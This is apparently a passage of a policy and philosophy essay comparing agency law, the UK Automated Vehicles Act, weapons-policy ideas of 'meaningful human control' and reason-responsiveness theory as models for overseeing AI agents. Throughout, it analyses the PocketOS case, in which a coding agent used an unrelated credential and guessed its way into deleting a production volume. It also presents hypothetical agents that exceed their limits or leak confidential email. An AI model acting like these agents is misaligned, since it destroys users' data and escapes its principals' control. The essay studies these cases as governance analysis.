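The wider law of agency covers anyone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain its main limit, which is authority. Suppose a boss tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although other services cost $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned FedEx, but the assistant had implied authority to use it because the assistant could reasonably believe the boss would agree. The relationship ends when the principal revokes it.

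By that test, the PocketOS agent had no authority to delete the volume. An assistant who finds a key in an unrelated drawer cannot reasonably believe that his boss wants him to use it to empty a storeroom. But agency law also protects outsiders who rely on apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own conduct makes the agent look authorized. Railway could argue that Crane's token made the agent look authorized. A human agent who exceeded his authority like this would owe PocketOS compensation, but the software had no money to pay it.

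An employer's liability for wrongs such as negligent driving is limited to the scope of employment. The employer is generally not liable when an employee is doing something that serves none of the employer's purposes, such as taking the delivery van on holiday. This limit would rarely protect the deployer of an AI agent. In the PocketOS case, the agent had no business of its own to pursue, and the deletion, though a terrible way to carry out PocketOS's task, was still part of that task.

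### Agency law for software

The case for borrowing from agency law is that principals, like programmers, cannot write complete instructions. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare implied authority with value alignment, the attempt to make an AI system act as people want even when its stated goal is incomplete. They argue that computer scientists have neglected two other parts of agency law, the duty of loyalty and the protection of third parties. For example, a shopping agent might favour sellers that pay its developer, or buy goods from a seller who does not know whom it is acting for.

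Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to analyse AI agents, but does not examine whether that law applies to them directly. Under the Restatement of Agency, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. Scholars disagree about this, and Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law may grow stronger as AI agents become more autonomous. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticises the agency-law approach for relying on the common law and leaving out civil, religious and customary law.

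Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to software. Agency begins when both sides consent, and software cannot consent. The law also uses penalties to deter misconduct by human agents. A disloyal agent can lose accrued pay, owe damages or face criminal charges, but a program has no pay to lose and is not aware of penalties in the way a person is. Developers use negative scores to train language models, but Desai and Riedl warn against thinking of those scores as pain.

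They also worry that companies would avoid responsibility by blaming the software. After Air Canada's chatbot promised the discount, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument.

The point about penalties weakens the comparison with referees. The referees' company could control a match it could not interrupt because the referees knew they would be assessed afterwards. A deployer can replace a model that performs badly, but the prospect of replacement gives it no such control over the model's next command. Training is the nearest equivalent to discipline, and the developer normally does that before the deployer uses the model. An employer can both give orders and penalize disobedience, but with AI agents these powers largely belong to different companies.

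Desai and Riedl would rely more on engineering. An agent can buy something online only if the seller's API accepts the order, so whoever runs the API can set limits that apply no matter what the agent tries. The PocketOS case only partly supports their view, since Railway's API accepted the deletion. But Railway's new 48-hour undo period protects customers whether the agent is careless or careful but mistaken.

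The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, took a similar view in a legal statement on AI harms published in July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the panel concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, as an employer is for an employee, because the system is not a person. Victims would have to rely on contract, negligence and other existing law. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the panel's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, sees AI agents as largely similar to traditional products and would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

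### The driver who is not driving

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Governments have relaxed this requirement twice. From March 2016, cars were allowed to take over driving tasks if their technology met United Nations vehicle rules or the driver could override it or switch it off, according to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*.

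The second change, Article 34 bis, took effect on 14 July 2022. A vehicle now counts as having a driver while it uses an automated system that complies with the country's technical rules and its law on how such vehicles operate (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS*, 2021). This looks like more than the mere clarification the UK government called it, since a country can now meet the requirement for a driver by regulating the system, even if nobody in the car could take over.

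Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the person in the car a new legal role, the "user-in-charge". Part 2, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, defines this as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged.

Control passes in stages. Until the person engages the self-driving feature, she is an ordinary driver. Once she engages it, she commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light, though she remains responsible for matters other than the driving, such as unpaid tolls. If she needs to take over, the car issues a transition demand, which gives her a set period to respond. When that period ends, she loses her immunity whether or not she has touched the wheel, unless the offence results from the car's failure to meet certain requirements of its authorisation.

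The Act also covers bad handovers, where the car puts itself in a dangerous position and an offence follows just after she takes the wheel. She is not guilty if the offence resulted from what the car did, unless she also contributed to it by driving below the standard of a careful and competent driver after the handover. If she climbs into the back seat, the law still treats her as the user-in-charge until someone else takes over or the feature is disengaged, much as an animal's last keeper remains its keeper.

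Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how it drives, as Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. Part 2 of the Act removes the user's liability for driving offences but does not transfer the offences to the company or anyone else. A car could therefore run a red light without any person having committed the offence, although the company would still have its regulatory obligations. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) incorrectly states that manufacturers or software developers become directly liable for these offences.

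### A user-in-charge for AI agents

Interface proposes applying the Act's principle to AI agents, which it sorts into five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, where they are clearly in charge, and developers would bear more at levels four and five. Interface recognises that people might then choose the most autonomous agents to escape liability, so it would still require users to choose and oversee agents with care. Under the Act, a user similarly commits an offence by using a self-driving car that was obviously in a dangerous state when the self-driving feature was engaged. The equivalent for an agent might be starting it on a computer that holds a live credential the agent does not need.

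The user is immune only if a regulator has approved the car. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the authorisation must specify how the self-driving feature is turned on and off, and where and in what circumstances the car can safely drive itself. Interface notes that no such regime exists for AI agents. It would be hard to create one for a general-purpose agent, since there is no equivalent of approving a car for motorways. A regulator could more easily approve an agent for a bounded job, such as editing code in a staging environment from which it can't reach live data.

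An agent would also need something like a transition demand. The failed login at PocketOS was a good time to make one, but the agent guessed instead of asking. If the agent decides when to ask, it won't ask when it is wrongly confident. Other software could trigger the demand more reliably, for instance by pausing any command that uses a credential from outside the task. Most coding agents can wait overnight for an answer without harming anyone, whereas a car that stops in a fast lane is a hazard.

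The user must then be able to take over. In a car, that means sitting within reach of the controls. Interface asks what the counterpart of steering and braking would be for an agent. A stop button is an obvious candidate for the brake. Steering is harder, because the user would have to understand half-finished work well enough to continue it.

Many AI agents already run with nobody in a position to take control. Britain allows a car to drive itself on the road without such a person only if it has a feature authorised for this and a licensed operator oversees the journey. Anyone who knowingly uses a car with neither a person able to take control nor that oversight commits an offence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the car kills someone. A company that leaves a coding agent running overnight needs no licence and does not have to name anyone to oversee the agent.

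## Meaningful human control in weapons policy

Weapons are designed to kill and destroy, so a person in control of one must decide what harm it does as well as prevent accidents. Under the laws of war, an attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (the rule of proportionality), and must take precautions to spare civilians. Since 2013, governments and campaigners have argued about how much of this a person must still do when a weapon can find and attack targets by itself.

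### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In a 2013 paper on British policy, the group asked the government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks". It also asked for a stronger commitment not to develop weapons that could attack without such control. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, quotes both requests in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). Zamani finds them confusing because the first treats meaningful human control as a duty, while the second uses it to identify forbidden weapons. The requests seem compatible, since a duty to control every attack rules out any weapon that attacks without control. But Article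 36 left the government to define "meaningful".

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing paper. They started from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, is not in control. They needed the word "meaningful" for the second premise, since "human control" alone would have covered the first.

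*Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes a real example of the second case, Israel's use of a system called Lavender early in the Gaza war. Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. At that pace, one operator could approve 180 targets an hour. If the reported error rate of 10% is right, 18 of those would be mistakes. Lavender did not fire anything, and a human was in the loop for every strike, but an operator working at that pace is very close to the button-presser whom Roff and Moyes wanted to exclude.

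By May 2014, "meaningful human control" had become a standard term in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, according to Zamani. States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers.

### What the person must know, decide and be able to do

Roff and Moyes listed four elements of meaningful control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the weapon, the surroundings and the outcome they want. People must judge and act in time, and be able to intervene in time. Finally, someone must be accountable. These duties begin with design and training before a war and continue with accountability after it. The central duty falls on the commander, who must decide about each attack while her information is still accurate.

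Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had asked for less in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They wrote that people must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Developers must also design and test the weapon, and the military must train its operators, so that control is effective. None of these requirements expressly says that anyone must be able to stop the weapon after launch. Horowitz and Scharre took existing weapons as their benchmark, and bullets and many kinds of missile can't be recalled once fired.

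In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) draw on two earlier reviews to list what definitions of meaningful human control usually have in common. The common features are training, clear information, enough time for the operator to take it in and decide, a means of intervening, thorough testing, and accountability from design to decommissioning.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and limiting the duration, area and scale of use. Militaries would use these weapons only where there are no civilians, and a human supervisor would be able to intervene and switch them off.

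The limits on time and area make the commander's knowledge more reliable. She may be able to establish that no civilians will enter a stretch of open ground in the next 20 minutes, but nobody could establish that for a whole province over a week. In the Red Cross's scheme, the commander therefore makes most of the decisions before releasing the weapon, within limits narrow enough for those decisions to stay valid. The supervisor deals with what she did not foresee.

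Zamani lists the elements of meaningful human control that the UN Secretary-General collected from states in 2024. People must have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to limit its tasks, targets, duration, area and scale. They must also be able to change its mission and to interrupt or deactivate it. Zamani objects that this suits some weapons better than others, since a munition that selects its own target may be impossible to call back. The list also includes the ability to exercise judgment "to the extent required by" the laws of war, but states disagree about how much judgment those laws require.

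The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini began by identifying three roles for the human. As a fail-safe, the person keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, so they must be able to notice the failure and stop the weapon in time. As an "accountability attractor", the person can be legally responsible for a violation, so they must know what they are authorising when they authorise it. As a moral agent, the person must make the decision to kill, because a machine cannot treat it as a moral decision.

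One person can fill some of these roles without the others. A supervisor who can abort an attack is a fail-safe, but the machine may still have chosen whom to attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require strict control by default and allow looser control only where states agree on an exception. For most AI agents, the third role matters less, since editing code is not a decision about anyone's life. The PocketOS deletion shows that the other two still matter. Nobody could stop the command, and the person who answered for it did not know that the token allowed it.

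### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The United States has its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply that judgment. Weapons must go through realistic testing and complete their attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop or get further input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them before the military fields them. Human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships by shooting at incoming objects do not need these approvals.

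The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the Pentagon released it. It also doesn't cover autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so it wouldn't apply to a military AI agent that broke into computer networks, however independently the agent acted.

The directive's text is less definite than Mako and Al-Thani's reading of it, in which people must in practice be able to intervene and override a weapon when necessary. The directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, and it incorporates a Pentagon principle that people should be able to switch off AI systems that behave in unintended ways. But it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", and it allows the military to build such weapons.

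Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 revision kept the 2012 wording and missed an opportunity to clarify it. The wording is deliberately vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement that the right level of judgment depends on the environment. A gun that defends against drones must fire within seconds, while a munition searching for targets in a city may leave time for a person to look. American diplomats add that the laws of war already require human judgment where it matters, and that a fixed standard would put armies at a disadvantage if their enemies ignored it.

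It is reasonable to treat those two weapons differently, but an operator can't tell from the word "appropriate" how much judgment either one needs. The department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. An outsider would therefore struggle to show that any weapon had failed the test.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase more specific in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would require human supervision, ways to intervene or terminate, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The draft keeps the word "judgment" but adds most of what supporters of "control" want. Liang thought its path through Congress was uncertain. On 5 June President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive,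 within 90 days according to Just Security's article, so its 2023 wording may change. The order followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the use of the company's models in fully autonomous weapons.

### Control against judgment

A commander can finish exercising judgment before launching a weapon, but control, as most of its supporters use the word, lasts as long as the weapon can still act. A commander who studies the map, launches a weapon and then leaves may have judged very well, but she has no power over what happens next.

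The best American argument for "judgment" uses the same example as Article 36, a person who merely presses a button. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States pointed out that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still approve its recommendations by reflex, exercising hardly any judgment. It added that automation can serve human judgment, as when a guided missile hits the commander's intended target and an unguided bomb misses it.

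Article 36 and the United States both hold that it isn't enough for a person to press a button. Article 36 requires meaningful control, while the United States asks for judgment instead of control. The American emphasis on judgment is sound, since a stop button is of little use to a person who isn't thinking. But a commander whose judgment ends at launch can't deal with anything they failed to foresee.

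The Geneva negotiating text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which looks like a compromise. "Context-appropriate" allows the flexibility that the United States wants, while "control" keeps the demand for some human power over the weapon. Many states want the phrase to apply throughout a weapon's life, from design to use.

The United States does accept the word "control" for nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use them in November 2024. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". These commitments concern the decision to launch, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile once it is in flight. They therefore resemble what the United States means by judgment in other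 weapons, but they allow no exceptions.

Russia calls human control an important constraint but opposes including both "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" in international agreements. In a comment to the UN in December 2024, it argued that such terms have no clear definition in international law. Its list of objectionable terms, which the Arms Control Association reproduces, includes "predictability" and "reliability". The objection is serious because if each government can decide for itself what "meaningful" means, a treaty that uses the word may restrain nobody, and a soldier can't tell in advance whether he is complying. But the laws of war already forbid "excessive" civilian harm without setting a numerical limit. States could also define the new terms by negotiating a treaty, but Russia has resisted such negotiations.

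Some people who want stricter rules also dislike the phrase. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, objects that "meaningful" can cover anything from a hand on the trigger to an engineer who wrote the targeting code years earlier. A military could also meet the requirement with a kill switch that nobody touches. He proposes "mindful" control, which would require the user to pay attention and deliberate. An interface could, for example, make the user check other sources for nearby civilians before approving an attack. This would deal with the 20-second approvals, but Holland Michel accepts that nobody can rush a mindful act. The standard would therefore be hardest to meet in missile defence, where there is the least time to think.

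Whether policy requires judgment or control also affects who has to exercise it. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and design the interface, commanders choose the targets, area and time, and operators watch and can stop an attack. The article argues that operators in some ways have the least control, because they tire, trust the machine too much or cannot keep up with it. On this view, better decisions by commanders may achieve more than a last-minute veto by an operator. But developers and commanders will probably not be watching when something unexpected happens.

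### Human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with "meaningful human command". Their model is mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, while leaving the method to them. They argue that close control defeats the purpose of building an autonomous machine. It also depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and it slows decisions when speed is an advantage. Officers have always commanded soldiers without controlling everything they do. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly about football referees whose company could not intervene during a match.

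In one fictional example, a driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify her and include a recommendation. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only way round adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

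Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the detour served the commander's main purpose, which was to save the soldier's life. It also shows how easily an order can become permission to exceed a limit. The order did not cover what to do if nobody answered, so the vehicle decided for itself what mattered most. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it encountered a bad credential. If its guess about the storage volume had been right, Crane might have approved the deletion afterwards too.

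An army trusts a lieutenant to fill such gaps because she has trained with her commander, shares the army's norms and may face a court martial if she goes too far. Hepworth and colleagues adopt the view that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. They would instead rely on testing, certification and joint training, and would make the machine's constraints reflect the legal and ethical limits on its commander. They admit that verifying this is an unsolved problem. For now, "command" describes a relationship armies would like to have with such machines more than one they can rely on.

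### The 2026 negotiations

The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. At the session of 2 to 6 March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard, using either "meaningful human control" or the wording of the negotiating text. Mako and Al-Thani report that the American delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Under that wording, a commander who took reasonable care and honestly believed an attack was lawful would probably comply, even if she couldn't stop the weapon after learning that the attack was unlawful.

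The expert group adopted a weakened report in September, and the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

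Løvold (2026) favours a treaty but gives a detailed account, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, of how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

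States adopted that version on 21 November. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it is legally binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross had warned during the conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control. It regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. In the meantime, each military follows its own policy. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, counts three different formulas among Australia's coalition partners alone.

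### Four hours over a valley

A loitering weapon is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The Israeli Harpy has hunted enemy radars in this way since the early 1990s. Suppose a commander releases a similar weapon over a valley 20 kilometres across, programmed to destroy any air-defence radar that transmits in the next four hours. Before launch, she checks that no civilians are near the places where she expects radars. In the third hour, a group of refugees stops to rest beside a mobile radar just as its crew switches it on.

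Her information was good at launch, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cross the valley in 24 minutes, so the traffic could be completely replaced ten times during the weapon's four hours. The table compares a version that nobody can contact after launch with one whose supervisor has a video link and can call off a dive.

| Formula | No contact after launch | Supervisor with a video link |
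|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Fails, because nobody can intervene in time | Passes if the supervisor has time to understand the scene |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes only if the commander's information is good enough for four hours | Passes more easily, because the supervisor can update that information |
| Red Cross | Fails on supervision, and probably on time and area | Still doubtful, because civilians can enter the valley |
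| Amoroso and Tamburrini | At most provides someone to hold responsible | Adds a fail-safe, but the machine still selects the target |
| US directive | Can pass after senior review if the weapon keeps to its time and area | Can pass after the same review |
| Geneva text | Doubtful, because there is judgment but little control after launch | Probably passes |
| Human command | Can pass if the weapon stays within the commander's intent | Passes |

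Most of the disagreement comes from the four hours and the size of the valley. If the commander released the weapon over one square kilometre of empty desert for ten minutes, her check before launch would cover nearly everything that could happen. Under several of the formulas that the uncontactable weapon fails, the fact that nobody could stop it would still be an objection, but a much weaker one.

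The answers also depend on the target. The Red Cross would ban the weapon if it targeted soldiers. Just Security's article on definitions considers a swarm of drones sent after a specific tank formation that scouts had spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch this seems to be a semi-autonomous attack, since a person has selected a specific group of targets. But the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. If they do, the swarm may have become an autonomous weapon in flight, although nobody has changed its software or orders.

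The video link helps the refugees only if the supervisor is watching and recognises them in time. With a link but no camera, she could call off the dive but would have no reason to. Unless she intervened, the weapon would attack, because its sensors detect radar signals and cannot detect people beside the radar.

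## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on a theory of free will to give the diplomats' phrase "meaningful human control" an exact meaning. On this account, a person can control a machine without watching it or being able to interrupt it. The machine's behaviour must follow the human reasons that matter in the situation, and somebody must understand the machine well enough to answer for it. If refugees in a valley give a commander a strong reason to call off an attack, but the loitering weapon would dive anyway, the account treats that mismatch as a failure of control, whether or not anyone has a stop button.

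### A car that could only turn right

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, argues that a person can control an act they could not have avoided, which many people assume is impossible. In his example, a driver steers his car to the right, unaware that the steering is faulty and that the car would veer right even if he tried to go another way. He never tries, and the car follows the wheel just as a sound car would. Fischer says the driver has "guidance control", because he actually guides the car, but lacks "regulative control", the power to make it go somewhere else.

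The same can be true of a decision. Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea and jumps in to save the child. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have forced him into the water. He could not have done otherwise, but he still deserves praise, since the guilt played no part in his decision. Fischer follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who made this argument in 1969. In a passage Fischer quotes, Frankfurt points out that one could remove whatever made the alternative impossible "without affecting what happened or why it happened".

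Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza hold that a person has guidance control when the process behind the decision responds to reasons and is the person's own. To test responsiveness, they hold fixed the actual process, such as Matthew's quick deliberation, and ask what it would have produced given good reason to act differently. Weak responsiveness means that at least one possible reason would have changed the act, and strong responsiveness means that any sufficient reason would have. Fischer and Ravizza require something in between, where the person must recognise reasons in a coherent pattern but need not always act on them. A weak-willed person is therefore still responsible, while someone with agoraphobia who sees why she should go outside to help, but cannot make herself do it, is not.

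A person's decision-making process is her own if she has taken responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for the effects. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, she is still responsible for the outcome.

For events outside the body, Fischer adds that the result must depend on what the person does. In his example, John sees a drowning child and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John may be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. A supervisor too lazy to press an AI agent's stop button would be in the same position if the button had never been connected. So guidance control requires a working connection between what the person does and what happens, even though it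 doesn't require alternatives.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to machines by treating the machine as part of the process through which a person acts. Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices stand between the person and the effect. Such a system would have behaved differently if the relevant human reasons had been different.

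This test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose someone watches Federer beat Nadal at Wimbledon on television and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final, but Federer goes on to win this year too. The viewer is right by luck, since he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. A machine can also be right by luck. One image classifier told wolves from huskies very reliably, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

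A system has to track facts as well as reasons, because a person's reasons depend on the facts. The PocketOS agent seems not to have tracked the facts. By its own account, it guessed that the volume belonged to staging, so it would presumably have sent the same command whatever the volume held.

Fischer compares Nozick's idea to strong responsiveness, which is more than he requires for a person to be responsible. So tracking, taken literally, sets a higher standard for a machine than for a responsible person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven relax this standard by allowing a threshold of reliability that suits the purpose. A higher standard for machines seems fair in any case, because a machine can't answer for its lapses as a weak-willed person can.

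The second condition, tracing, applies to the people who help to design, program, operate or deploy the system. At least one of them must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The system fails the tracing condition because no one meets both requirements, although nobody has bad intentions.

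The word "tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check beforehand whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and then cannot avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to the skipped check. If the designers made the check impossible, responsibility may trace back to them.

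Neither condition requires intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the military scholar Mark Roorda that a weapon can be under control with no operator involved at the moment of attack, though they doubt that today's commanders understand such weapons well enough. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, instead define meaningful human control as a combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. Giving the weapon over the valley a sensor that recognised civilians and aborted the dive would improve tracking even if it left the supervisor with nothing to do, but Liu and Xu would still want a person who could step in.

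### Braking now and getting home

A driver who turns right may at once intend to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work tomorrow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order such reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. Proximal reasons are simple and immediate, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more general and usually concern a later time, such as the plan to get home safely. Social norms and laws are more distal still, so the scale includes people who are not near the car.

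They use the scale to analyse a fatal accident in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. The company argued that he had not been monitoring the car, despite several warnings. The car responded to his proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car could not serve that intention by itself. It didn't detect the lorry, and it also couldn't detect that he was unable to step in, so it could not respond by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane.

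Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control. A car that had pulled over by itself would have done so without the driver's decision, but it would have done what he wanted. This is hard to accept for anyone who equates control with steering, but it makes more sense given that the driver would have chosen such a car that morning.

They also sketch a rule for conflicts between reasons, under which the car responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives home herself through thick fog. The car lets her drive until it swerves around a wreck she has not seen, because continuing straight would have conflicted with her plan to get home safely. Then John reaches the same wreck. He knows he has a duty to help, but he is tired and accelerates. The car disconnects the pedals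 and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his wish to go home.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present this as one possible policy, without advocating it. Its weakness is that a more distal reason isn't always a better one. Suppose a driver plans to be home by seven, then feels sick and wants to stop. The rule would keep the car moving unless someone had thought to include a still more distal reason, such as health. John's case also shows that a car can count as under human control when the person in the driving seat isn't the one controlling it, since the humans in control that night are lawmakers.

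### The email agent that breaks a confidence

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes an agent that handles email for a professor who leads a research group. It answers routine messages, arranges meetings and deals with dozens of items an hour. Sometimes it forwards an unpublished manuscript. Each time it has decent reasons: the correspondent asked, the manuscript bears on the question, and the recipient is a fellow researcher. After half a dozen such emails, confidential work is circulating more widely than the professor would ever have allowed.

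Suppose her only instruction on the matter was to send colleagues the background material they ask for, and the agent always followed it. If the manuscript had already been published, she would have had no reason to protect it, but the agent would have sent exactly the same emails. Its behaviour therefore did not depend on her commitment to confidentiality, so it fails the tracking condition even though it never disobeyed her.

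Some failures are visible only across many actions. Baum and colleagues imagine the same agent declining meetings when the professor's diary is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent mostly turns away students she is supposed to supervise. She could approve each refusal and still miss the pattern. Baum and colleagues propose that she state commitments, such as supervising her students, before the agent starts.

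### Whose reasons count

People around an agent often want different things. For example, a professor may want a quick reply, her co-author may want secrecy, and the university has its own policy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the system respond to human reasons, and which people and reasons are relevant depends on the case. A system can therefore ignore its operator and still be under control, if it responds well enough to the reasons of its designers or of legislators.

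The obvious objection is that this makes the definition too easy to satisfy, because almost any behaviour suits somebody's reasons and a company could choose that person after the event. The definition's proponents reply that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral judgment no definition can make for us, and that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about a given case. This is fair, but it means the condition can't settle a dispute between the professor and her co-author. The condition is more useful where everyone agrees. Nobody at PocketOS, Railway, Cursor or Anthropic had a reason to want the bookings deleted, so the deletion fails the condition whichever of them we choose.

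Another dispute is whether the system should track the reasons people have or the reasons they ought to have. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, whose argument Baum and colleagues set out, favours the second. He distinguishes motivating reasons, which move a person to act, from normative reasons, which count for or against an act whether or not anyone cares about them. If the professor has forgotten that a manuscript is confidential, an agent that tracks only her motivating reasons will send it out.

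Veluwenkamp also sees a problem with his own view, which is that some normative reasons may apply to everyone equally. If everyone has a reason to prevent harm, a system that responds to that reason doesn't track one person's reasons more than another's, so tracking can no longer be used to identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from roles. The professor must protect the manuscript because she is a member of her university, and must see the students because she supervises them, so these reasons are hers in particular. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where somebody has such a role.

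That is a reasonable limit for an agent at work, but the normative reading has another problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They count the weapon as under her control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. If only good reasons counted, she would not be in control of the weapon when she is most to blame. It seems better to let "control" cover bad purposes and object to them separately. An agent could still alert the professor to what she has forgotten, since keeping confidences is presumably among her own more distal reasons.

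### Measuring it

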